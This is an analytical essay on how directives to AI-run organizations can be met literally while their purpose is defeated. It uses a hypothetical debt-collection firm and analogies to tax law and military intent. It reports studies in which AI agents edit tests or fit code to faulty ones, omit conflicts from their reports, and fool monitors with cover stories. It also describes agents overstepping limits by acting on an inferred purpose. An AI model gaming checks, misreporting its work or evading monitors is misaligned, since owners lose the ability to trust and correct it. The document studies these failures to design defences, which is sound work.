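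Neither side's case is complete, but the arguments for judging compliance by the text are mostly arguments against punishing someone for breaking an unstated rule. They are much weaker as reasons not to fix a gap in the directive once everyone has seen it. Apple itself accepts that a court may amend an order for the future.

### The middle position in tax law

Tax authorities have the same problem on a larger scale, since taxpayers can save money by finding gaps in a long statute. Many countries have adopted a general anti-avoidance rule. The authority still applies the ordinary text in most cases, but the rule lets it cancel the tax benefit of a scheme that complies with the text but defeats its purpose.

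The UK version is the general anti-abuse rule, which Parliament enacted in the Finance Act 2013. It applies when two conditions are met. First, it must be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. Second, the arrangement must be abusive, which means that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The Act lists circumstances to consider, including whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is meant to exploit shortcomings in the provisions.

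Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test because a tribunal can rule against the taxpayer only if it finds the scheme unreasonable and also concludes that nobody could reasonably hold the opposite view.

Other safeguards address the danger of invented purposes. The tax authority, HMRC, has to prove that an arrangement is abusive. It must normally obtain an opinion from an independent advisory panel before it acts, and a tribunal has to take that opinion into account. If the arrangement follows established practice that HMRC had accepted, that counts in the taxpayer's favour. The basic remedy is a "just and reasonable" adjustment that removes the tax advantage. For its first three years, the rule had no penalty of its own and was mainly a means of correction. In 2016, Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the advantage removed.

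The rule also gives taxpayers some advance notice that they can exploit the text only so far, but it does not name the forbidden schemes. The injunction against Apple contained no such warning, although Ninth Circuit precedent since 2014 had allowed courts to find contempt for violating an order's spirit.

If the owners of the debt-collection firm had adopted a similar rule before sending the throttle to protect debtors, the three standards would give different answers.

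| What the firm does | By the text | By a UK-style rule | By the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers unit D for 30 days to make the throttled calls | Complies | Fails, as a contrived step that serves mainly to escape the limit | Fails |
| Leaves an old load balancer running, which sends the calls to unit C | Complies | Probably complies, since nobody arranged it to escape the limit | Fails |
| Works through the backlog slowly after the order expires | Complies | Complies if reasonable people could disagree about it | Depends on whether the owners wanted the calls cancelled or only delayed |
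| Lets unit C grow as it had planned before the order | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The UK-style rule catches the clearest abuse and spares the firm in doubtful cases, but it would miss much of the damage. Debtors whose phones ring because of the load balancer get no relief from it, and the firm could learn to choose methods that are merely debatable. For a tax authority, certainty may justify these gaps, but owners who can easily correct their own firm have less reason to accept them.

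### Which premises carry over to an AI-run organization

The notice argument is much weaker for an AI-run firm, because a firm that is unsure whether unit C may take the throttled accounts can ask its owners and wait. Apple could also have asked the court. At the Ninth Circuit, Apple argued that the disagreement called for clarification, not sanctions, and Epic replied that Apple had never sought guidance, according to The Mac Observer's *Apple finds support from appeals judges in Epic App Store fight*. But asking a court involves lawyers, an opponent and a long wait, while a firm's agents could ask its owners in seconds.

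Owners can also correct the firm without finding it guilty or fining it, by adding unit C to the scope on the day they discover the extra calls. Courts have a similar option. Epic Games (2026) told the Supreme Court that the district court could modify the injunction even if Apple were not in contempt. If correction is the only consequence, it is hardly unfair to the firm for the owners to explain on 5 November what they meant on 2 November.

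This holds best when the principal owns the firm. If the principal is a regulator that can fine the firm or withdraw its licence, the firm's owners bear the loss, and they have the same claim to fair notice as Apple's shareholders. A regulator could reasonably judge compliance by purpose when deciding whether to amend a directive and by text when deciding whether to impose a penalty.

The drafter's duty to be specific applies less well to typed directives. A judge who wants to forbid prohibitive commissions can add a sentence, but an owner who can fill in only a type, a scope and a duration has nowhere to write "and do not make these calls from another unit". It would be odd to hold this omission against the owner if the owner had not chosen the format.

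Invented purposes may be a greater danger here than in court. The injunction against Apple followed a long written judgment that explained the harm it was meant to cure, whereas the throttle is a few lines of JSON with no reasons. Suppose the owners see poor revenue in November and complain that the firm should have protected its income by using unit C. The agents could not prove that the order was meant to protect debtors' peace. Unless the owners write the purpose into the directive when they send it, either side can later claim a purpose that suits it.

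It should be easier to establish whether the evader knew the directive's purpose, because the owners could require the firm to keep every message between its agents and read them without a dispute over legal privilege. The messages may also show that no agent saw the whole effect, or that the agents made an honest mistake about what the owners wanted.

The argument about repeated evasion also applies strongly to directives. The owners can amend a directive much faster than a court can amend an injunction, but the firm may find its next outlet even faster, and a 30-day directive could expire before the owners notice the first outlet.

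### When acting on purpose goes too far

The argument so far favours judging compliance by purpose, at least between owners and their own firm. But a court makes that judgment after a party has acted, while an AI-run firm that expects it has to decide in advance what its owners would want. The firm may then do things that nobody ordered.

Suppose the firm's agents read the 400 complaints and conclude that the owners want debtors left in peace. They halve unit C's calls as well, and they keep the limit after 1 December because the review has not finished. They also write off 20,000 small debts so that those debtors no longer need to be called. Each step serves the inferred purpose, but the last gives away money that belongs to the firm's clients. If the owners had told the agents to follow the purpose without limit, the owners would struggle to say which instruction the agents broke.

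Judging compliance by the text protects against agents that overreach because they misjudge a directive's purpose. A directive that means only what its fields contain sets a clear limit on what agents may do, and a program can verify that they stayed within it. This protection matters more for an AI-run organization than for Apple, which was unlikely to go too far in helping developers avoid its commission. Agents that can act quickly on a mistaken inference could do more harm than agents that read their orders too narrowly, particularly if the action is hard to undo.

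The two concerns are compatible if purpose can forbid actions but cannot authorize them. The Ninth Circuit's opinion includes a version of this idea, quoting Justice Frankfurter's description of an order's "implicit command to refrain from action designed to defeat it". Such a command would stop the firm from registering unit D to make the throttled calls, but it would not permit the agents to write off any debt, because a duty not to defeat an order is narrower than a duty to achieve its aim. Faithful execution has the same limit, since it leaves the firm's other activity alone.

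The distinction is harder to apply when the firm has to act to leave things as they were. The load balancer sends calls to unit C unless somebody changes its settings, and an agent that changes them is doing something the directive did not order. The agent should ask the owners. While it waits, it could hold the accounts in the queues at A and B, because the firm can make a delayed call later but cannot take back one it has made.

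## Which features of a directive format reduce the failure

Seven features could make it harder for the debt-collection firm to comply with the throttle directive while defeating its purpose. One is a field that states the purpose, which the throttle lacks. The purpose can rule out an evasion only if the firm's agents know what it is. The other features are a scope defined by effect, a cap on the firm's total, a baseline fixed from earlier data, a staged return to normal, a duty to report and ask, and a rule on which part of the directive prevails.

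### A stated purpose

The owners could add one sentence to the throttle: "Debtors get fewer calls while the owners review complaints." This mainly prevents honest mistakes and later disputes about what the owners wanted. The sentence takes almost no effort to write, although a regulator might not want to reveal its reasons to a firm under investigation.

A firm can still ignore the purpose field, because the nightly check can't test whether the firm has followed a sentence. The stated purpose is also one more piece of text that a firm can satisfy literally. Agents that follow a purpose too eagerly may do things nobody ordered, such as writing off debts.

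US Army doctrine pairs each unit's task with a purpose. For example, a company might have to seize a bridge so that the rest of its battalion can cross a river. If the enemy destroys the bridge, a company commander who knows the purpose can look for a ford instead of occupying the ruins. The order also contains the commander's intent, a short statement of the whole operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation the commander wants at the end. This lets subordinates adapt without waiting for new orders when the plan no longer fits.

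Recipients of a directive don't always understand its intent correctly. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer, published a study of this in four battalions in 2000. Battalion commanders wrote orders, and Shattuck then presented their company commanders with unexpected developments. The company commanders chose what their battalion commander would have wanted in only about a third of cases. These officers shared a profession with their commanders and had no revenue target that conflicted with the orders, so an AI-run firm that was willing to comply could probably misread a purpose too. The study doesn't show how much worse the officers would have done without a statement of intent.

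One Army remedy is the backbrief, in which subordinates explain to the commander how they plan to carry out the order. Before 2 November, the owners could ask the firm's agents what will happen to the 5,000 calls a day that A and B will no longer make. If the agents answer that unit C will make them, the owners can correct the plan before those calls start.

### A scope defined by effect, and a cap on the total

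The owners could apply the directive to "all calls to debtors by the firm or anyone acting for it" instead of listing units. This covers unit C, a newly registered unit D, sub-agents with their own identifiers, and contractors. Like the ownership rule in export controls, it covers bodies created after the order was written.

The words "acting for it" leave a new gap. If the firm sells 20,000 of its debts to another agency, the buyer makes its calls on its own behalf, so the scope doesn't cover them. Checking is also harder because the firm's log doesn't contain a contractor's calls, so the owners would need records from the contractor or the telephone companies.

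If the owners widen a directive's scope, they also need to choose a suitable number. A 50% throttle on every unit would halve unit C's calls too. The owners can avoid this by capping the firm's total at 7,000 calls a day, which is the total it would make if it faithfully executed the original throttle. If unit C then makes more calls, another unit has to make fewer, and the leakage ratio stays at zero as long as the firm keeps to the cap and counts every call.

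The cap is a poor replacement for the unit limits if the complaints are about how particular agents behave. With only a cap on the total, unit A could keep making 6,000 calls a day while B and C shared the other 1,000. Neither kind of limit affects which calls the firm chooses to keep.

A cap also blocks legitimate growth. In an earlier version of the example, unit C had agreed in September to make 5,000 calls a day for a new client from 2 November. The original throttle did not affect that contract. Under a cap of 7,000, the firm has to break the contract, cut its other calls almost to nothing or ask the owners for an exemption.

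### An earlier baseline and a staged return

To stop the firm from inflating its baseline, the owners can take it from September's log, which ends before the firm could have known about the order. But an old baseline may no longer be accurate. If the firm makes 8,000 calls a day in a quiet September and 12,000 in November, a limit based on September is stricter than the owners intended. Using the same months of the previous year would account for the season but not for growth. And if the owners send throttles often and always look back two months, agents that expect another throttle have a reason to keep call volumes high all year.

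To prevent a burst of calls when the throttle ends, the owners can set limits for the period that follows. For example, they could keep the cap at 7,000 until they, not the firm, decide the review is over, then raise it to 9,500 for 30 days and 12,000 for another 60. Staging the increase helps, as it did with Müller and Jansen's heat pumps, where a gradual release roughly halved the peak.

If the review closes on 1 December, the firm can't exceed its ordinary volume until 2 March. By then, many of the postponed calls will be worthless because debtors have paid or the firm has contacted them in the ordinary way. But the 30 days at 9,500 also suppress another 75,000 calls, raising the backlog from 150,000 to 225,000. In the profit model used earlier, those 30 days cost the firm about £15,600, even if the review has cleared it of fault.

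### A duty to report and a duty to ask

A duty to report displaced or postponed work shortens the time before the owners notice an evasion, though it doesn't prevent one. On 3 November, the firm would have to report that it had moved 5,000 calls from A and B to C. A bare status code like those OASIS accepts in OpenC2 would not be enough, so a format for organizations would have to require this report.

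Coding experiments suggest that agents often don't volunteer such information. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven recent models 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent was told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. It could pass them all only by editing the tests against instructions or by changing its program to fit the faulty test. The tests resemble a directive's field check, and the specification its purpose.

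Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 episodes altogether. They recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but explained it clearly in only 30% of the final reports. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of its 120. The percentages are approximate because two AI judges coded the reports, and one of them was a model under study. The wide gap between recognizing a conflict and reporting it is still a good reason to make reporting an explicit duty.

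The directive can also require the firm to ask its owners before it takes a step that meets the limits but may defeat the purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which introduced the method of contradictory tests, tested something similar in a version that let agents flag a faulty task for a human. In tasks from large software projects, this option reduced cheating by the OpenAI models GPT-5 (from 54% to 9%) and o3 (from 49% to 12%). It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

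Part of that reduction may be mechanical, because raising the flag ended the run, leaving no further chance to cheat. A firm that stops and waits for an answer also can't cheat while it waits, so the result still supports a duty to ask. But when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered agents a way to abandon or skip impossible tasks, specification gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models and stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

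Questions take up the owners' time, and a firm can also use them to hide what it isn't raising. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests that an AI system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its goals match the human's. It adds that the number of questions alone would be a poor sign, because a system could ask about matters both sides already agree on and stay silent about the rest. The debt-collection firm could ask its owners 30 questions a day about the wording of its scripts and never mention unit C.

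### A rule on which prevails

When a step is within a directive's limits but contrary to its purpose, the agent needs to know which takes priority. Ozer and Nti's original instructions gave both the specification and the tests without saying which took priority. The two Claude models followed the specification unprompted in all 240 of their episodes, while the other five models generally favored the tests.

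Ozer and Nti then added a short passage in which they told the agent to give the specification priority over a contradictory test, not to change its code to fit that test, and to explain the conflict in its report, which they described as an acceptable outcome. With this passage, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes, and the agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. In the matching episodes without the passage, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. The researchers added this condition after seeing their main results, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance.

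A suitable rule for directives comes from the dispute over text and purpose. The purpose can rule out a step that the limits allow, but it cannot authorize a step that the directive does not mention. This rule blocks evasions that no field covers, such as selling 20,000 debts to an agency that will call the debtors at once.

The rule leaves a new gap because agents can deny there is a conflict. In Ozer and Nti's transcripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the tests "the source of truth", and Qwen3.7-Plus described a specification as misleading. An agent at the firm could likewise decide that debtors hardly mind calls from unit C. Applying the rule also takes human or AI judgement, because no simple program can determine whether a step defeats a purpose.

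### Clearer instructions or explicit bans

Ozer and Nti's passage combined a clearer priority, a ban on a shortcut and an acceptable way for the agent to fail. Owners who write a directive would want to know which of these reduced the failure.

*ImpossibleBench* found that wording had large effects, but mainly on short problems. The loosest instruction was to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest was to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to fit the code to it.

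| Tasks and model | Cheating with looser wording | Cheating with strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems, o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Large software projects, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Large software projects, Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

Every version, including the loosest, forbade agents to modify the tests. That ban helped little on the short problems, because the agents could write programs that detected the faulty test and returned the answer it required. A ban on one method has the same weakness as a list of units. The strict wording worked better, but it combined a broader ban with clearer guidance, so comparing it with the loosest wording doesn't show how much each change helped.

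*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested increasingly explicit instructions in three text-based puzzles with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Some agents received only the rules of the game, others were also told to follow the rules, and others were explicitly banned from hacking and unintended behaviour. Cheating fell at each step for all five models but did not reach zero. Clarity and prohibition therefore both seem to help, with the ban reducing cheating further than a general instruction to follow the rules.

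Making the ban more specific can also reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task but much less in the programming tasks. They point out that real users would not know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such specific bans.

METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, reported in 2025 that the model o3 still cheated in most runs of a task after various requests not to. The task involved speeding up the training of a language model. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a version of this task. Stating that it had to do the training and could not copy a reference model did not help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. With so few runs, the true rate under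 the warning could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The evidence doesn't support a single explanation. Clearer priorities, specific bans, warnings and permission to stop have each coincided with less cheating, and models respond to them differently. Ozer and Nti got their perfect result with recent models, but also on tiny tasks in which one test plainly contradicted one sentence. *ImpossibleBench* found much weaker effects in large software projects, where a conflict is harder to notice. An AI-run firm with thousands of accounts is probably more like those projects.

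### The rewritten throttle

With all seven features, the throttle on the debt-collection firm might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "throttle",
  "purpose": "Debtors get fewer calls while the owners review complaints",
  "scope": "all calls to debtors by the firm or anyone acting for it",
  "max_calls_per_day": {"unit_A": 3000, "unit_B": 2000, "total": 7000},
  "baseline_period": "2026-09-01/2026-09-30",
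  "duration": {
    "start": "2026-11-02",
    "until": "owners close the review",
    "afterwards": [
      {"days": 30, "total": 9500},
      {"days": 60, "total": 12000}
    ]
  },
  "report_daily": ["calls moved", "calls postponed"],
  "ask_before": "any step that meets the limits but may defeat the purpose",
  "precedence": "purpose can rule out a permitted step, not authorize a new one"
}
```

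A program can still check the numbers, but somebody has to judge the last three fields. While the throttle is in force, the program makes three comparisons a day, for unit A, unit B and the total, and then one a day for 90 days afterwards. If the owners close the review on 1 December, that comes to 180 comparisons instead of 60.

The table shows whether the earlier evasions work against each version. The two rows about extra calls, by unit C and by a contractor, describe two forms of the same evasion.

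| What the firm does | Original throttle | Rewritten throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Unit C makes 5,000 extra calls a day | Passes | Fails, with 12,000 calls against a cap of 7,000 |
| A contractor makes the 5,000 calls | Passes | Fails if the owners obtain the contractor's records |
| The firm makes 15,000 extra calls a day from 2 December | Passes | Fails, with 27,000 calls against a cap of 9,500 |
| Unit A makes 6,000 calls and logs half as record checks | Passes if the program skips record checks | Fails, because every call to a debtor counts |
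| The firm sends two text messages for each suppressed call | Passes | Passes |

The firm can still send the text messages because every limit applies only to calls. It makes 7,000 calls and sends 10,000 messages a day, so debtors hear from it 17,000 times instead of 12,000. It hasn't moved or postponed any calls, so it has nothing to report. The precedence rule doesn't help either, because debtors are getting fewer calls and the firm has therefore complied literally with the purpose field. This is still the failure defined earlier, since anyone who reads the 400 complaints would understand that debtors wanted to be left alone.

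The owners could change the purpose to "debtors hear from the firm less often" and the scope to all forms of contact. The firm might then send fewer but more frightening letters. A broader purpose covers more evasions but gives the agents more to interpret and the owners more to check.

### When the cap cuts calls that help debtors

Suppose 600 of unit C's 2,000 daily calls offer payment breaks to people who have lost their jobs. The original throttle does not affect these calls, but under the rewritten one, each counts towards the 7,000 calls the firm may make. At that volume, another payment call is worth roughly 83p after costs in the profit model, so a firm that pursues revenue would replace the hardship calls with payment calls. Over 30 days, it would make 18,000 fewer offers of payment breaks while meeting every limit.

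The purpose as written doesn't protect these debtors, since they get fewer of the calls they need. The owners could exempt hardship calls from the cap, but the firm could then relabel its payment calls as hardship calls. They could instead exempt only calls in which the firm grants a payment break. Those calls are harder to fake because the firm gives up money each time, but this rule discourages agents from calling people who may turn the offer down.

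### Why no list of fields is complete

The text messages and the hardship calls are gaps like those found in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane destroyed the crop, even though the agreement seems complete. Parties leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

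The same reasoning applies to directives. Each field restricts some feature of the firm's conduct, such as who makes a call or on which day. A format has a finite number of fields, but conduct can vary in ways nobody has thought to list. This argument draws on experience with contracts and doesn't prove that every directive has a gap worth exploiting. For example, a halt that cuts off a firm's phones, computers and bank accounts leaves very few such gaps.

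Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with norms from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. The researchers conjecture that aligned AI systems will need to consult outside norms as people do. The purpose, precedence and asking fields are a modest attempt to write some of these implied terms into a directive.

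### Making evasion costly or visible

A defender of formats could reply that an incomplete directive is enough if evading it gains nothing, or if the evasion is obvious enough for the owners to step in.

In the profit model, the most valuable suppressed call is worth about 83p to the firm. The owners don't have to block every route for it if each remaining route costs the firm more than that. If they audit one call in 20 and charge the firm £17 for each audited call it moved without permission, the expected penalty is 85p per moved call, so moving calls is no longer profitable. Text messages may remain profitable, but the firm gains less from them if debtors find them easier to ignore than calls.

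This reply is persuasive up to a point, but making evasion visible takes work. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors review transcripts of successful cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% in the large software projects. One agent described its cheating as a way to maintain "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this. A firm could just as easily describe its calls from unit C as "continuity of service".

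Telling agents that a human will review their work affects some models more than others. In Ozer and Nti's original experiment, half the episodes included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. With the note, cheating fell from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated about as often as before, although they reasoned more about being caught. The overall effect across the five models in the original plan was not statistically significant.

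Catching the first evasion may be especially useful. Roth and colleagues had agents play a word game ten times in a row, and an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again. This suggests that daily reports are more useful at the beginning of a directive than at the end, although it doesn't prove that one evasion causes the next. Some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start.

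### Changing the goal instead of the format

None of the seven features changes the firm's revenue goal, so the firm still gains from any route the directive leaves open. The owners could instead change what the firm gains.

In the profit model, the owners could replace the limits with a charge of about 83p on every call to a debtor, whoever makes it. The firm would then stop at 7,000 calls a day because the next one would lose money. It would gain nothing by moving calls to unit C, and the owners wouldn't need a list of units or a baseline. But the charge works only if the owners know the firm's costs and revenues well enough to set it. The firm could also postpone calls until the charge ended or switch to text messages, which the charge doesn't cover.

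A more thorough change would reward the firm for broader results. Economists have found that when contracts are incomplete, it can be best to sell a business to the person who runs it, who then bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A system that tags photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage, all of which suffer if the tags offend people. The debt-collection firm could be judged partly on how many complaints it receives and how many clients it keeps, though it could find ways to game these measures too.

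Research on training gives some reason to prefer changing the goal. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four language models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The instructions ranged from a request to cheat to a ban on it. All four learned to cheat. The bans delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and under a ban the models' written reasoning often hid what they were doing. If an AI-run firm keeps training its agents on revenue while a throttle is in force, the wording of the throttle may gradually lose its effect. The result is less relevant if the agents don't learn during those 30 days.

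The evidence is less clear on whether an easier target would help. Roth and colleagues found that cheating generally rose as their games became harder, which suggests that owners should lower a revenue target when they restrict the means of reaching it. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in large software projects, where agents cheated more on the tasks that were originally easier. The type of pressure may also matter. In another exploratory finding, repeated criticism for failure raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's registered tests, while a threat of shutdown made no difference.

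Changing a goal has wider effects than sending a directive. A firm that gives less weight to revenue may also neglect accounts that nobody has complained about. The owners may be unable to change the goal if it comes from the training of a model they rent. A regulator usually can't rewrite a firm's goal either, though it can impose charges. If a regulator sends ten firms the same throttle and checks only the fields, the firms that respect the throttle's purpose lose business to those that don't. NIST describes a similar unfairness in AI evaluations, where loopholes in effect penalize models that follow the intent of their instructions.

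Owners can combine the two approaches at little cost. In the profit model, obeying the rewritten throttle faithfully costs the firm about £78,000, of which £62,500 falls in the first 30 days and the rest in the staged return. When the owners send the directive, they could lower the firm's revenue target to allow for that loss and write in the purpose field that missing the old target is acceptable, just as a sentence told Ozer and Nti's agents that they could leave a test failing. These changes would remove the pressure on agents that work towards a fixed target, but agents that always seek more profit would still need the limits.
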